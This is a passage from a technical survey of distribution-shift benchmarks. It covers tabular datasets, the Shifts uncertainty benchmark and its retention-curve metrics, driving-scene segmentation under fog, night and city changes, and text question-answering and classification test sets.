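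Choosing a remedy for the wrong cause of a performance drop can cancel the benefit, which may be why DANN's feature matching did not help on FMoW's satellite images. When Cai and colleagues decomposed the drop, DANN lost less performance than ERM to changed features but more to a changed relation between features and labels.

General-purpose robustness methods don't remove the need for a diagnosis. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the WhyShift study expanded in 2025, compared 45 methods on eight datasets. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and model type and tuning mattered more than the range of shifts a method guarded against.

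### Splits by time

Companies usually test a model on data from after its training period, but public tabular datasets often don't allow this. *TabReD* (2024) found 53 existing benchmark datasets that may have drifted over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date. It introduced eight datasets with timestamps, from Kaggle competitions and a large technology company. One task is to estimate how long a restaurant order will take to cook.

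Training noise can hide small differences between methods on these splits. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), XGBoost's error on one TabReD task had a standard deviation of 0.0004, compared with 0.07 for one of the neural networks.

### Tabular pretrained models

Unlike the methods above, TabPFN and similar models are pretrained on millions of small, mostly synthetic tables. A user then supplies labeled rows and new unlabeled rows, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that the labeled and unlabeled rows of each synthetic table come from the same process, so the model learns to predict as if there were no shift between them.

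*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models, including four versions of TabPFN, on TableShift's credit, voting and blood lead tasks. It used AUC, which a model can't raise by always giving the common answer. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest drops were on blood lead, so that task does involve a real loss of discrimination, which the accuracy scores didn't show. Models with higher ID scores tended to have higher OOD scores, and none was consistently more robust than this pattern predicts.

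The study included no boosted trees, so it can't show whether pretrained models handle the shifts better or worse than older methods. Its comparison of pretraining data is also unreliable, because the study groups Google's TabFM with models pretrained on real tables but elsewhere describes TabFM's training data as synthetic. The study's voting table has 37,548 training rows, compared with 4,159 in the original TableShift, so scores on that task can't be compared between the two.

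*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) builds shift into pretraining by using synthetic tables whose underlying causal process changes over time. On Nguyen and colleagues' 14 datasets, it did not close the gap and lowered OOD accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. But accuracy fell clearly only on PACS, CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, image collections with no shift over time, so the test was partly outside the method's purpose.

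Nguyen and colleagues propose an alarm that needs no labels for the new rows. It briefly retrains the model's output layers to contradict the model's own predictions on the new rows while staying correct on a small labeled set of familiar ones. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these two goals conflict and the error on the familiar set stays high. An unusually low error therefore signals a shift. On the 14 datasets, the alarm matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms on harmless ones. Their proof that the alarm works covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten datasets they checked met the proof's conditions.

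The alarm also can't detect a pure concept shift, such as the swapped cat and dog labels, because the inputs stay the same. WhyShift found this kind of shift behind most large drops in performance between places, and detecting it requires at least some labels from the new place.

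## The Shifts dataset and tests of model uncertainty

The alarm that Nguyen and colleagues propose warns that a whole batch of data has shifted, but people who rely on a model also need to know which individual predictions to doubt. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) assume that nobody can collect enough data to make a model robust everywhere. They argue that a model should therefore give each prediction an *uncertainty* score, which is high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. A self-driving car could then hand control to a human operator when the score is high.

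Malinin and colleagues check whether higher uncertainty goes with larger errors, on test sets that mix familiar and shifted data. Earlier researchers had mostly tested robustness and uncertainty separately, and they often judged uncertainty scores by how well the scores separated shifted examples from familiar ones. That separation doesn't reliably identify errors, because a model can be right about a shifted example and wrong about a rare familiar one.

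Shifts uses domain labels such as climate or city only to analyse results, whereas WILDS lets methods such as IRM train on domain labels. Shifts has this restriction because a deployed model often gets no information about whether or how its data have shifted.

### Weather, translation and traffic

Most of the data come from services run by Yandex, a Russian internet company. The weather task uses 10 million records from about 8,000 weather stations. Each record has 123 inputs, including the output of three forecasting systems, and a model must predict either the air temperature or one of nine combinations of cloud and precipitation.

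| | Climate types | Dates | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | tropical, dry, mild temperate | September 2018 to 8 April 2019 | 3,129,592 |
| Development, familiar | same as training | same as training | 50,000 |
| Development, shifted | snow | 8 July to 1 September 2019 | 50,000 |
| Evaluation, familiar | same as training | same as training | 561,105 |
| Evaluation, shifted | snow, polar | 14 May to 8 July 2019 | 576,626 |

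Climate and season change together in this split. The shifted records come from colder climates but have higher average temperatures, probably because they were taken mostly in the northern summer, while the training records were taken mostly in the northern winter.

In the translation task, models train on 62 million public pairs of English and Russian sentences, mainly from news and parliamentary text. The familiar evaluation set has 3,000 news sentences, and the shifted set has 3,063 sentences from Reddit, with slang, spelling mistakes and emojis.

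The motion task has 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by Yandex's self-driving cars. From the first five seconds and a map, a model predicts where other vehicles will go in the next five. It can give up to five paths, each with a confidence weight, and gives one uncertainty score for the whole prediction. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted evaluation scenes come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor in any weather. Yandex oversampled scenes on which its existing system made mistakes, so errors are probably larger here than in everyday driving.

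### Ensembles under shift

Malinin and colleagues used *ensembles* as baselines. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models trained separately, usually with different random seeds. It needs no domain labels, and disagreement between its members provides an uncertainty score. The weather ensembles have ten boosted-tree models, the translation ensemble has three neural networks, and the motion ensemble described below has five.

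| | Single model, familiar | Single model, shifted | Ensemble, familiar | Ensemble, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature error (°C, root mean square) | 1.60 | 2.60 | 1.52 | 2.37 |
| Precipitation accuracy | 66.7% | 44.5% | 68.2% | 46.7% |
| Translation quality (BLEU, out of 100) | 29.5 | 21.0 | 30.1 | 21.5 |
| Distance from the real path to the closest predicted one (metres) | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 1.01 |

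The ensembles beat the single models on all four measures. But they hardly narrow the gap between familiar and shifted data, except on temperature, where the gap falls from 1.00 to 0.85 degrees.

Some of each gap probably reflects harder data. Always predicting the most common precipitation class is right for 37.9% of the familiar records but 30.0% of the shifted ones. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference, and slang allows more good translations that don't match it. The translation models date from 2021, so their scores don't show how well current language models would handle Reddit posts.

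For the weather task, Malinin and colleagues also retrained the ensembles on a wider range of records. The table shows the ensembles' performance on the shifted evaluation set.

| Training data | Temperature error | Precipitation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.37 | 46.7% |
| Original plus other climates | 2.26 | 50.4% |
| Original plus later months | 2.16 | 50.2% |
| Original plus both | 2.04 | 53.0% |

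Adding both kinds of record removes 0.33 degrees of the 0.85-degree gap and about 6 of the 21.5 points of lost accuracy. Much of the rest may remain because summer weather in cold climates is harder to predict from these inputs. However, the added records seem to cover new climates or new months, but not both together. If so, the model still never trained on a snowy climate in summer, and the experiment understates the effect of the shift.

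### Retention curves

An *error-retention curve* imitates a team in which a model passes its most doubtful cases to a person who always knows the answer:

1. Sort the predictions by uncertainty.
2. Replace the most uncertain prediction with the true answer, which has an error of zero.
3. Calculate the average error over all the examples, including the replaced one.
4. Repeat until none of the model's own predictions are left.

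The area under this curve, called R-AUC, is lower when the model makes smaller errors or when its largest errors have the highest uncertainty.

An *F1-retention curve* treats a prediction as acceptable if its error is within a set limit, which is one degree for temperature. At each step, precision is the share of the remaining predictions that are acceptable, and recall is the share of all acceptable predictions that remain. F1 combines the two as in iWildCam, and a larger area under the curve (F1-AUC) is supposed to be better.

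Suppose a model makes five temperature forecasts. Their errors, ordered from the most certain forecast to the least, are 0, 1, 3, 1 and 5 degrees.

| Forecasts kept | Mean squared error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

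Replacing the forecast that was wrong by five degrees reduces the error a lot. The next replacement reduces it very little, because the model was less certain about a forecast that was wrong by one degree than about one that was wrong by three. With straight lines between the points, the area under the error curve is 1.6. Swapping those two forecasts in the order would reduce the area to 1.28, the lowest possible for these errors. A random order would give an average area of 3.6, half the initial error of 7.2.

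A model with a mean squared error of 3.2 and meaningless uncertainty scores would also get an R-AUC of 1.6 on average, so R-AUC alone can't distinguish an inaccurate model with useful uncertainty scores from a more accurate model with useless ones.

### Separating accuracy from uncertainty

One way to separate the two is to divide R-AUC by the area for a random order. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, similarly reports an area relative to a baseline for the same reason. The published Shifts averages allow a rough calculation of this ratio for the full evaluation sets. A ratio of 100% means that the uncertainty scores are no better than a random order.

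| | Mean error | R-AUC | R-AUC relative to random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, single model | 4.67 | 2.32 | 99% |
| Temperature, ensemble | 4.00 | 1.34 | 67% |
| Translation, single model | 73.2 | 34.8 | 95% |
| Translation, ensemble | 72.8 | 34.6 | 95% |
| Motion (BC), single model | 67.9 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Motion (BC), ensemble | 65.2 | 10.6 | 32% |
| Motion (DIM), single model | 55.6 | 14.3 | 52% |
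| Motion (DIM), ensemble | 56.7 | 15.2 | 53% |

In temperature prediction, the ensemble's mean squared error is 14% lower than a single model's and its R-AUC is 42% lower, so most of the improvement in R-AUC comes from better uncertainty scores. In translation, the small improvement comes entirely from accuracy. Malinin and colleagues warn that this can happen when most errors are of similar size, because the order in which errors are replaced then matters little. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models on one task than for comparing tasks.

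BC and DIM are two motion models. The mean error here is cNLL, a likelihood-based measure. Malinin and colleagues introduced it because a model can score well on confidence-weighted average distance by predicting a path straight ahead at a T-junction, where cars only turn left or right. By this measure DIM is more accurate than BC, but BC has the better R-AUC because its uncertainty scores are more informative.

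A more serious flaw is that F1-AUC can fall when forecasts improve. If all five forecasts in the example were within one degree, its value would be 0.61, lower than the 0.64 for the forecasts in the table. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that F1-AUC falls as accuracy rises above about 56%. This may explain why a single BC model's F1-AUC in the motion task rises from 64.9% on familiar scenes to 65.5% on shifted ones, even though its mean error also rises, from 60 to 99. The error-retention curve doesn't have this problem, and Traub and colleagues recommend an equivalent measure.

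The best uncertainty score also depends on its purpose. For an ensemble of $M$ models that each predict a mean temperature $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, the total uncertainty is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{expected noise}},$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means. Total uncertainty was better than disagreement alone at finding unacceptable forecasts, with an F1-AUC of 52.4% compared with 49.8%. Disagreement was better at telling shifted records from familiar ones, with an AUC of 78% compared with 66%. In the motion task, the AUC for detecting shifted scenes was only 51% to 53%, barely better than guessing. A score can therefore be useful for finding errors even if it can't detect the shift.

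### The 2021 challenge

Yandex and researchers from Oxford and Cambridge ran a competition on the three tasks in 2021. According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, 50 participants developed models and 17 teams and individuals entered the final phase. Nobody beat the translation baseline, so that track had no winner.

*More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) describes the winning weather entry, an ensemble of 20 neural networks. Its R-AUC was 1.141, compared with 1.335 for the boosted-tree baseline, which came 55th among 73 submissions. Bondarenko argues that trees can't extrapolate beyond their training data. Malinin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their ensemble of neural networks had almost the same temperature error as the trees on familiar records (1.51 versus 1.52) but a lower error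 on shifted records (2.24 versus 2.37).

*3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists the leading entries in the motion track with several measures of error. The last column below shows the same comparison with a random order.

| | R-AUC (decided the ranking) | cNLL | Average distance, weighted by confidence (metres) | Distance to the closest path (metres) | R-AUC relative to random order |
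|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.57 | 65.1 | 1.08 | 0.82 | 32% |
| First place | 2.57 | 15.7 | 1.85 | 0.53 | 33% |
| Second place | 2.62 | 15.6 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 34% |
| Third place | 8.64 | 61.9 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 28% |

The winner's R-AUC and cNLL were both 76% below the baseline's, so nearly all the progress was in accuracy, although the competition was also meant to encourage better uncertainty scores. The runner-up beat the winner on all five measures of error that Tseng and colleagues list, but lost because its uncertainty scores were slightly less informative. The third-place entry had the most informative scores of the four by this rough measure, but its predictions were far less accurate than those of the top two.

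The runner-up, *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021), used one network to predict paths and another to estimate uncertainty, which makes it easier to see where an improvement comes from. A better path predictor lowered cNLL from 17.0 to 15.6 and R-AUC from 2.94 to 2.62. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022), a later paper on the motion data, tries to improve the uncertainty scores directly by adding a term to the training loss that encourages uncertainty to match the size of the error.

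### Brain scans and ship engines

*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added two tasks. In the first, a model marks multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional brain scans. It trains on only 33 scans, from three French cities and one Dutch city. The shifted evaluation set has 74 scans from Lausanne, which are kept private, so researchers have to submit their models for testing.

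The score measures the overlap between the model's markings and those of experts, adjusted for the total volume of lesions. The best ensemble's score fell from 71.4% on data from familiar hospitals to 59.5% on data from Lausanne. Hospitals differ in their marking guidelines and number of experts, so part of the drop may come from differences in how people label lesions.

One result shows that a combined score can favour a less accurate model. *Dropout* randomly switches off parts of a network, and repeated runs with dropout give slightly different answers that work like an ensemble. On shifted scans from Ljubljana, this lowered overlap from 48.4% to 44.7% but improved the combined score, R-AUC, from 8.76 to 6.77. Whether a hospital should prefer the dropout model depends on whether an expert has time to check the uncertain areas. In Shifts 2.0, Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that they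 don't test this, and that nobody knows the best way to show detailed uncertainty to a doctor.

The other new task is to predict a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, its draft (how deep it sits in the water), the weather and similar inputs. The data cover four years on one ship and are split by wind speed and time. Malinin and colleagues also made a simulated version with the same inputs, where a physics model calculates the power. Another simulated set covers all combinations of conditions evenly, including rare ones such as high speed in a storm. The table gives the root mean square error, in kilowatts, of three ensembles.

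| | Real, familiar | Real, shifted | Simulated, familiar | Simulated, shifted | Simulated, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural networks | 1,264 | 1,928 | 1,076 | 1,099 | 1,427 |
| Variational neural networks | 1,243 | 1,895 | 1,069 | 1,104 | 1,446 |
| Symbolic models (explicit formulas) | 1,393 | 2,341 | 1,117 | 1,133 | 1,204 |

For the variational networks, whose weights are probability distributions, the shift adds 652 kW of error on the real data but only 35 kW on the simulated data. The inputs are the same in both, so unfamiliar inputs probably explain little of the added error on the real data. More seems to come from conditions that the dataset doesn't fully record, such as marine growth on the hull, drifting sensors and the state of the sea. That would be the same kind of concept shift that WhyShift found between places, although the simulation is also simpler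 than a real ship, which may explain part of the difference.

The symbolic models perform worst on real data but have the lowest error on the even mix of conditions. On that mix, the ordinary networks' error is 19% higher than the symbolic models', but their R-AUC, which also accounts for uncertainty, is better (4.20 compared with 4.41, where lower is better).

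## Driving data across weather, darkness and cities

Yandex's motion data change the city and the weather together, so they can't show which change does more harm. Other driving datasets are designed to vary the conditions or the place separately. Most of them test *perception*, the part of a self-driving system that identifies what is in a camera image.

Two perception tasks are common. In *object detection*, a model draws a box around each car, pedestrian or other object. In *semantic segmentation*, it assigns every pixel a class, such as road, sidewalk or person. The usual segmentation score starts from the intersection over union of each class,

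$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, $FP$ those it wrongly assigns to it and $FN$ those it misses. If a bus covers 100 pixels and a model marks 100 pixels as bus, 80 of them correctly, the IoU is 80/120, or 67%. The average over all classes is the mIoU.

Many studies train on Cityscapes, a set of central European street scenes on which models are scored across 19 classes. It has 2,975 training images, and its scenes are mainly in daylight and good weather.

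### ACDC

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 pictures of Swiss streets, split evenly between fog, night, rain and snow. It also includes pictures taken along the same routes in normal conditions, with GPS records used to match each fog, night, rain or snow picture to a clear one of the same place.

Annotators first label the adverse picture, then use the clear one to fill in or correct unclear areas, so a dark patch can be relabelled "road". They can't use the clear picture to find a hidden pedestrian, because the traffic was different on that drive. A separate mask records which pixels were uncertain.

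This mask can be used to test a model's confidence estimates. The score rises when the model has low confidence on uncertain pixels and falls when it has low confidence on clear ones. DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network, scored 67.8% with its own confidence values, less than the 70.0% it scored with full confidence everywhere. With the mask itself as its confidence, it scored 73.3%.

ACDC has enough labels to train on, which allows the test-to-test comparison that was not possible in WILDS. The table splits each model's performance drop into the part due to difficulty and the part due to shift. The Mask2Former scores come from *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024).

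| mIoU | Cityscapes to Cityscapes | Cityscapes to ACDC | ACDC to ACDC | Difficulty | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | 65.1% | 38.0% | 55.3% | 9.8 | 17.3 |
| HRNet | 80.4% | 35.3% | 75.0% | 5.4 | 39.7 |
| Mask2Former | 83.7% | 65.7% | 76.3% | 7.4 | 10.6 |

The shift accounts for more than half of every drop. Its true share may be larger, because ACDC has only 1,600 training images, and more images would probably raise the scores of models trained and tested on ACDC.

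HRNet beat the older DeepLabv2 by 15 points on Cityscapes but did worse than DeepLabv2 on ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that HRNet had fitted Cityscapes too closely. A single HRNet trained on both datasets handled both, reaching 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC.

They also trained DeepLabv3+ on one condition at a time and tested it on all four:

| Training pictures | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
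|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% |
| ACDC, fog | 68.7% | 40.7% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| ACDC, night | 58.5% | 59.2% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| ACDC, rain | 65.2% | 46.0% | 73.5% | 63.5% |
| ACDC, snow | 59.2% | 38.0% | 69.3% | 70.5% |

The Cityscapes model performs worst at night, and models trained on other conditions also do badly there. Models trained on night data transfer better to the other conditions than models trained on those conditions transfer to night.

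The table also casts doubt on how well ACDC isolates the weather. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that it does, because ACDC and Cityscapes both come from central Europe. But a model trained on about 400 foggy pictures beats the Cityscapes model in rain, in snow and at night, none of which were in its training data. Bad conditions may share features such as low contrast. The ACDC pictures may also share a camera, a labeling style or a type of road that Cityscapes lacks. Testing a Cityscapes model on ACDC's clear pictures, 1,503 of which have labels, would help separate these explanations.

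Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight methods for adapting DeepLabv2 with unlabeled ACDC pictures, and most did not improve on its score of 38.0%. Training with labels for only 100 ACDC pictures gave 47.1%, more than any of the eight methods. The methods ran with default settings, which their developers had chosen for moving from computer-generated to real pictures, so tuning might have helped. Researchers still use ACDC to test adaptation methods, for example in *ICM* (2026).

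### Dark Zurich and MUSES

Dark Zurich is an earlier dataset for night alone. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2020) describes 2,416 unlabeled night images and 2,920 unlabeled twilight images, each with a daytime counterpart, and 201 labeled night images for testing. The paper's method adapts a daytime model first to twilight and then to night, using the daytime counterparts to guide its predictions on the dark images.

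This method worked better than the eight general methods did on ACDC. The network RefineNet, trained on Cityscapes, scored 29.0% on ACDC's night pictures, and the method raised this to 40.8% without any night labels. With ACDC's labels, RefineNet reached 55.5%.

ACDC treats night as a fourth condition alongside fog, rain and snow. MUSES, a newer Swiss dataset with 2,500 labeled pictures, has clear, foggy, rainy and snowy scenes both by day and by night. Each picture comes with readings from a lidar (which measures distance with lasers), a radar and an event camera (which records changes in brightness).

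Annotators again worked in two stages. In the second, they could also use the other sensors, neighbouring video frames and a clear picture. They spent 4.6 hours per picture, compared with about 90 minutes for Cityscapes. The second stage raised the share of labeled pixels by about ten points, to 78.5%, and produced about 1.5 times as many labeled objects.

The extra labels made the test much harder. Brödermann and colleagues scored one model on both sets of labels using panoptic quality, a measure that also requires the model to separate individual objects. The model scored 58.0% on the first-stage labels and 46.9% on the final ones. A test set that leaves out whatever people can't recognize in the image therefore overstates how well models perform.

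On MUSES, a camera-only model scored 49.4% by day and 39.4% at night, while a model with all four sensors scored 54.1% and 49.7%. The additional sensors cut the gap between day and night from 10 points to about 4. Both models were trained on every condition, so this gap reflects the difficulty of night pictures rather than unfamiliarity with them.

### From one city to another

In *No More Discrimination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested a Cityscapes-trained model on Google Street View pictures from four other cities, with 100 labeled locations in each. Its mIoU was 64.6% on Cityscapes but 39.2% in Tokyo, 38.5% in Rio, 38.2% in Rome and 35.1% in Taipei. They report that scores fell with distance from Frankfurt, but Tokyo scored highest of the four and Rome, by far the nearest, scored third.

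A drop of 25 to 30 points looks as serious as many of the losses on ACDC, but the change of city probably explains only part of it. Street View also uses different cameras, and different annotators labeled its pictures. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 90 labeled pictures from the test city, it reached only 43.8% to 49.1%, recovering between a fifth and two fifths of the drop. The remainder could reflect harder pictures, too few local labels or unreliable scores for rare classes. In Rome, the IoU for traffic lights was zero even after local training.

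A split within one dataset avoids some of these problems. *BDD100K* (2018) introduced 100,000 driving videos from many drivers in several US regions, with tags for weather, scene type and time of day. Koh and colleagues considered the dataset for WILDS and tested two splits. The task was to identify which of nine object types, such as buses and traffic lights, appear in an image.

| Shift | Training pictures | Familiar test | Shifted test |
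|---|---|---|---|
| Place | New York | 87.9% | 86.9% in California |
| Time of day | day and night mixed | 87.1% | 89.7% outside daytime |

They left BDD100K out because neither drop was substantial. They attribute the small drops to the task being too easy, since a model can recognize a car at night by its tail lights even though it may not be able to draw an accurate box around it. Earlier studies of detection and segmentation had found lower scores at night.

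About half of the training pictures in the time split were taken outside daytime, so this was only a subpopulation shift. The score is an average accuracy over nine yes-or-no questions, so it may hide failures on rare types of object, as accuracy did on TableShift's blood lead task.

The results above can't establish that place matters less than weather, because the small drop for place comes from an easy task and the large drops for weather come from a hard one. It is still reasonable to expect this, at least within one country. A bus in California looks much like a bus in New York, and a training set from thousands of drivers already covers many cameras and streets, whereas darkness and fog remove information from the picture. Moving between countries could cause errors that a move between US states would not reveal, for example from the scooters and shop signs in Taipei that Chen and colleagues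 mention as unusual in Frankfurt.

Researchers don't agree on what to call a change of dataset. *Bridge* (2026) trains on Cityscapes, tests on BDD100K and calls the shift "cross-camera", although the continent, weather and time of day also change.

### Recorded weather and added fog

Foggy Cityscapes takes the opposite approach and adds artificial fog to the original pictures. As *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) describes, it uses a physical model and the estimated distance of each pixel, and keeps the labels and the split unchanged. In the standard model of fog, a pixel with original colour $R$ at distance $d$ gets the new colour

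$$I = R\,e^{-\beta d} + L\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $L$ is the colour of the fog and $\beta$ its density. *Robust Onion* (2026) lists three densities, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. At the lowest, an object 50 metres away keeps 78% of its original colour, and at the highest 37%.

Adding synthetic fog to an image leaves the street, traffic, camera and labels unchanged, so any drop in a model's performance must come from the fog. Researchers can also measure how the drop grows as the fog gets denser. But the formula used to add the fog leaves out other effects of real weather, such as wet roads, headlight glare and water on the lens. ACDC includes these effects and shows the same place in each pair of images, but the traffic and light also change between them.

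Training on synthetic fog did not help with real fog. On ACDC's foggy pictures, a model trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6%, compared with 46.4% for RefineNet trained on the original clear pictures. A method that also used real foggy pictures from Zurich reached 51.2%, and RefineNet trained on ACDC's own foggy pictures reached 63.6%. A good score on synthetic fog is therefore weak evidence of good performance in real fog. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) still uses synthetic rain and fog for all its tests on shifted data.

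### Controlled splits of traffic data

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, look for a middle way, with real recordings from a single source and a split that targets one factor. They use about 45,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in which a model predicts where vehicles will go. A first function gives each scene a value for the chosen factor, and a second holds out the scenes at one extreme for testing. They built three benchmarks:

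- *BackgroundAgents* holds out the 15% of scenes with the most road users that don't affect the self-driving car, and deletes those road users from the test scenes.
- *EgoSafeShift* holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest safety-relevance score, such as those where other vehicles cross the car's path.
- *Environments* holds out groups of scenes with unusual road layouts, mostly long, straight roads.

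Each model predicts six paths per vehicle. The error is the distance between the real end point and the closest predicted one, and the table shows how much larger it is on the held-out scenes. The naive model uses only the vehicle's own past movement, not the map or other traffic.

| | Naive | AutoBot | SceneTransformer | Wayformer | MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | +1% | −1% | +1% | +1% | 0% |
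| BackgroundAgents | +12% | +27% | +23% | +21% | +21% |
| EgoSafeShift | +3% | +21% | +8% | +11% | +11% |
| Environments | −5% | +37% | +17% | +8% | +8% |

The Environments results are the most informative. The naive model's error falls slightly, which suggests that movement on these roads is no harder to predict. The other four models still do worse, so unfamiliar layouts are a likely cause. On the other two benchmarks, the naive model also does worse, so some of the increase in error there may come from harder scenes.

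The benchmarks don't fully isolate their factors. The test sets of BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift overlap by 1%, well below the 8% expected of two random test sets of this size. Scenes with many irrelevant road users therefore tend to have low safety scores, and holding out one kind of scene changes the share of the other. Navarro and colleagues instead treat the small overlap as evidence that the benchmarks measure separate things. They also trained each model only once per benchmark, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

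The suite has no split by weather or place. Navarro and colleagues note that trajectory datasets rarely record the weather, but they suggest adding geographic transfer, citing nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. A split between the two cities would include a change in the side of the road people drive on.

### Recent models and remaining gaps

Mask2Former, a 2022 model pretrained on ImageNet, lost 18 points between Cityscapes and ACDC, compared with 45 for HRNet, so using a better general model helped more than any of the adaptation methods in the original ACDC study.

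Newer pretrained models don't automatically do better. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) tests models that identify classes from their written names. After training on seven Cityscapes classes, they scored 36.6% to 44.6% on all 19 classes in ACDC. This task is harder than usual because most of the classes are new, as well as the weather. *U-SEG* (2026) reports that DINOv2, a large model pretrained on unlabeled images, trailed a basic ResNet-50 after training on Cityscapes, despite DINOv2's strong results in an earlier robustness challenge. The paper attributes this to the lack of variety in Cityscapes.

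Scores have changed little for small networks trained with ACDC labels. *LiDSeg* (2026), which is designed to use less computation, reaches 75.07%, about the same as HRNet's 75.0% from 2021. Night is still the hardest condition.

The labeled pictures also cover a narrow part of driving. ACDC and MUSES both come from Switzerland, while IDD-AW, from the Indian institute IIIT, has 5,000 pictures of rain, fog, snow and low light on less orderly roads. ACDC also doesn't score anything outside its 19 classes, and MUSES annotators put rare objects such as wheelchairs in a catch-all class. Other benchmarks test unusual objects directly. According to *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), CAOS does this by pasting them into BDD100K pictures.

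These datasets are recordings, so none of them tests *closed-loop* driving, in which a model's output changes what happens next. The scores don't measure danger either, since missing a pedestrian in the car's path lowers mIoU no more than missing one of the same size on the sidewalk.

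## Text classification and language models

Text can be divided into domains in more ways than street scenes, which have recorded cities and weather to define them. A text domain can be a source such as Reddit, a topic, an author, a dialect or an annotation project, in which one team collects and labels texts under one set of instructions. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, note that "domain" has no agreed definition and that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) usually treat a whole dataset as one.

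Differences between writers can affect a benchmark's results even if nobody planned to test for them. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reports that two users wrote 65% of the hate speech in one collection of tweets, and that their tweets are in both the training and test sets. A model could score well on this collection by recognizing those two users' habits. WILDS avoids this problem in its Amazon reviews dataset by testing on users who aren't in the training set.

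### Four new test sets for SQuAD

SQuAD is a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, where each answer is a stretch of the passage. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for it, much as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They changed the source of the passages but kept almost everything else the same, including the passage lengths and the instructions and interface that crowd workers used to write the questions.

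They tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard and answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves. The F1 score here measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

| Source of the passages | Questions | Average drop for models (F1 points) | Drop for people (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
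| Amazon reviews | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

People scored 3.0 points lower on Amazon reviews than on the original test set, but they also scored 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia set, which came from the same source as the original. Most of their drop on Amazon therefore probably has little to do with the reviews. Compared with the new Wikipedia set, people scored only 0.3 points lower on Amazon while models scored about 16 points lower, so greater difficulty for people can't explain the models' drop.

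Miller and colleagues also compared the sets by answer type, sentence structure and required reasoning, but these differences explained little. Training on six question-answering datasets instead of SQuAD alone helped some models. The best of them beat every SQuAD model on Reddit and Amazon, but many others gained little or nothing. All these models date from 2020 or earlier.

### How GLUE-X and BOSS choose their test sets

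Writing new questions is expensive, so most text benchmarks reuse existing datasets. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training data of GLUE, an older collection of language tasks, and adds 15 test datasets with matching label types. For example, a model trained on sentences from movie reviews is also tested on product reviews.

Scores on the new datasets were 20% lower on average. The score of the best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, while the human score fell from 87.1 to 80.1. The human scores on three of the eight tasks were provisional. The gap between people and models varied by task. ELECTRA-large scored higher than people at judging sentiment (94.7 vs. 92.4) but much lower at judging whether sentences are grammatical (37.9 vs. 59.0).

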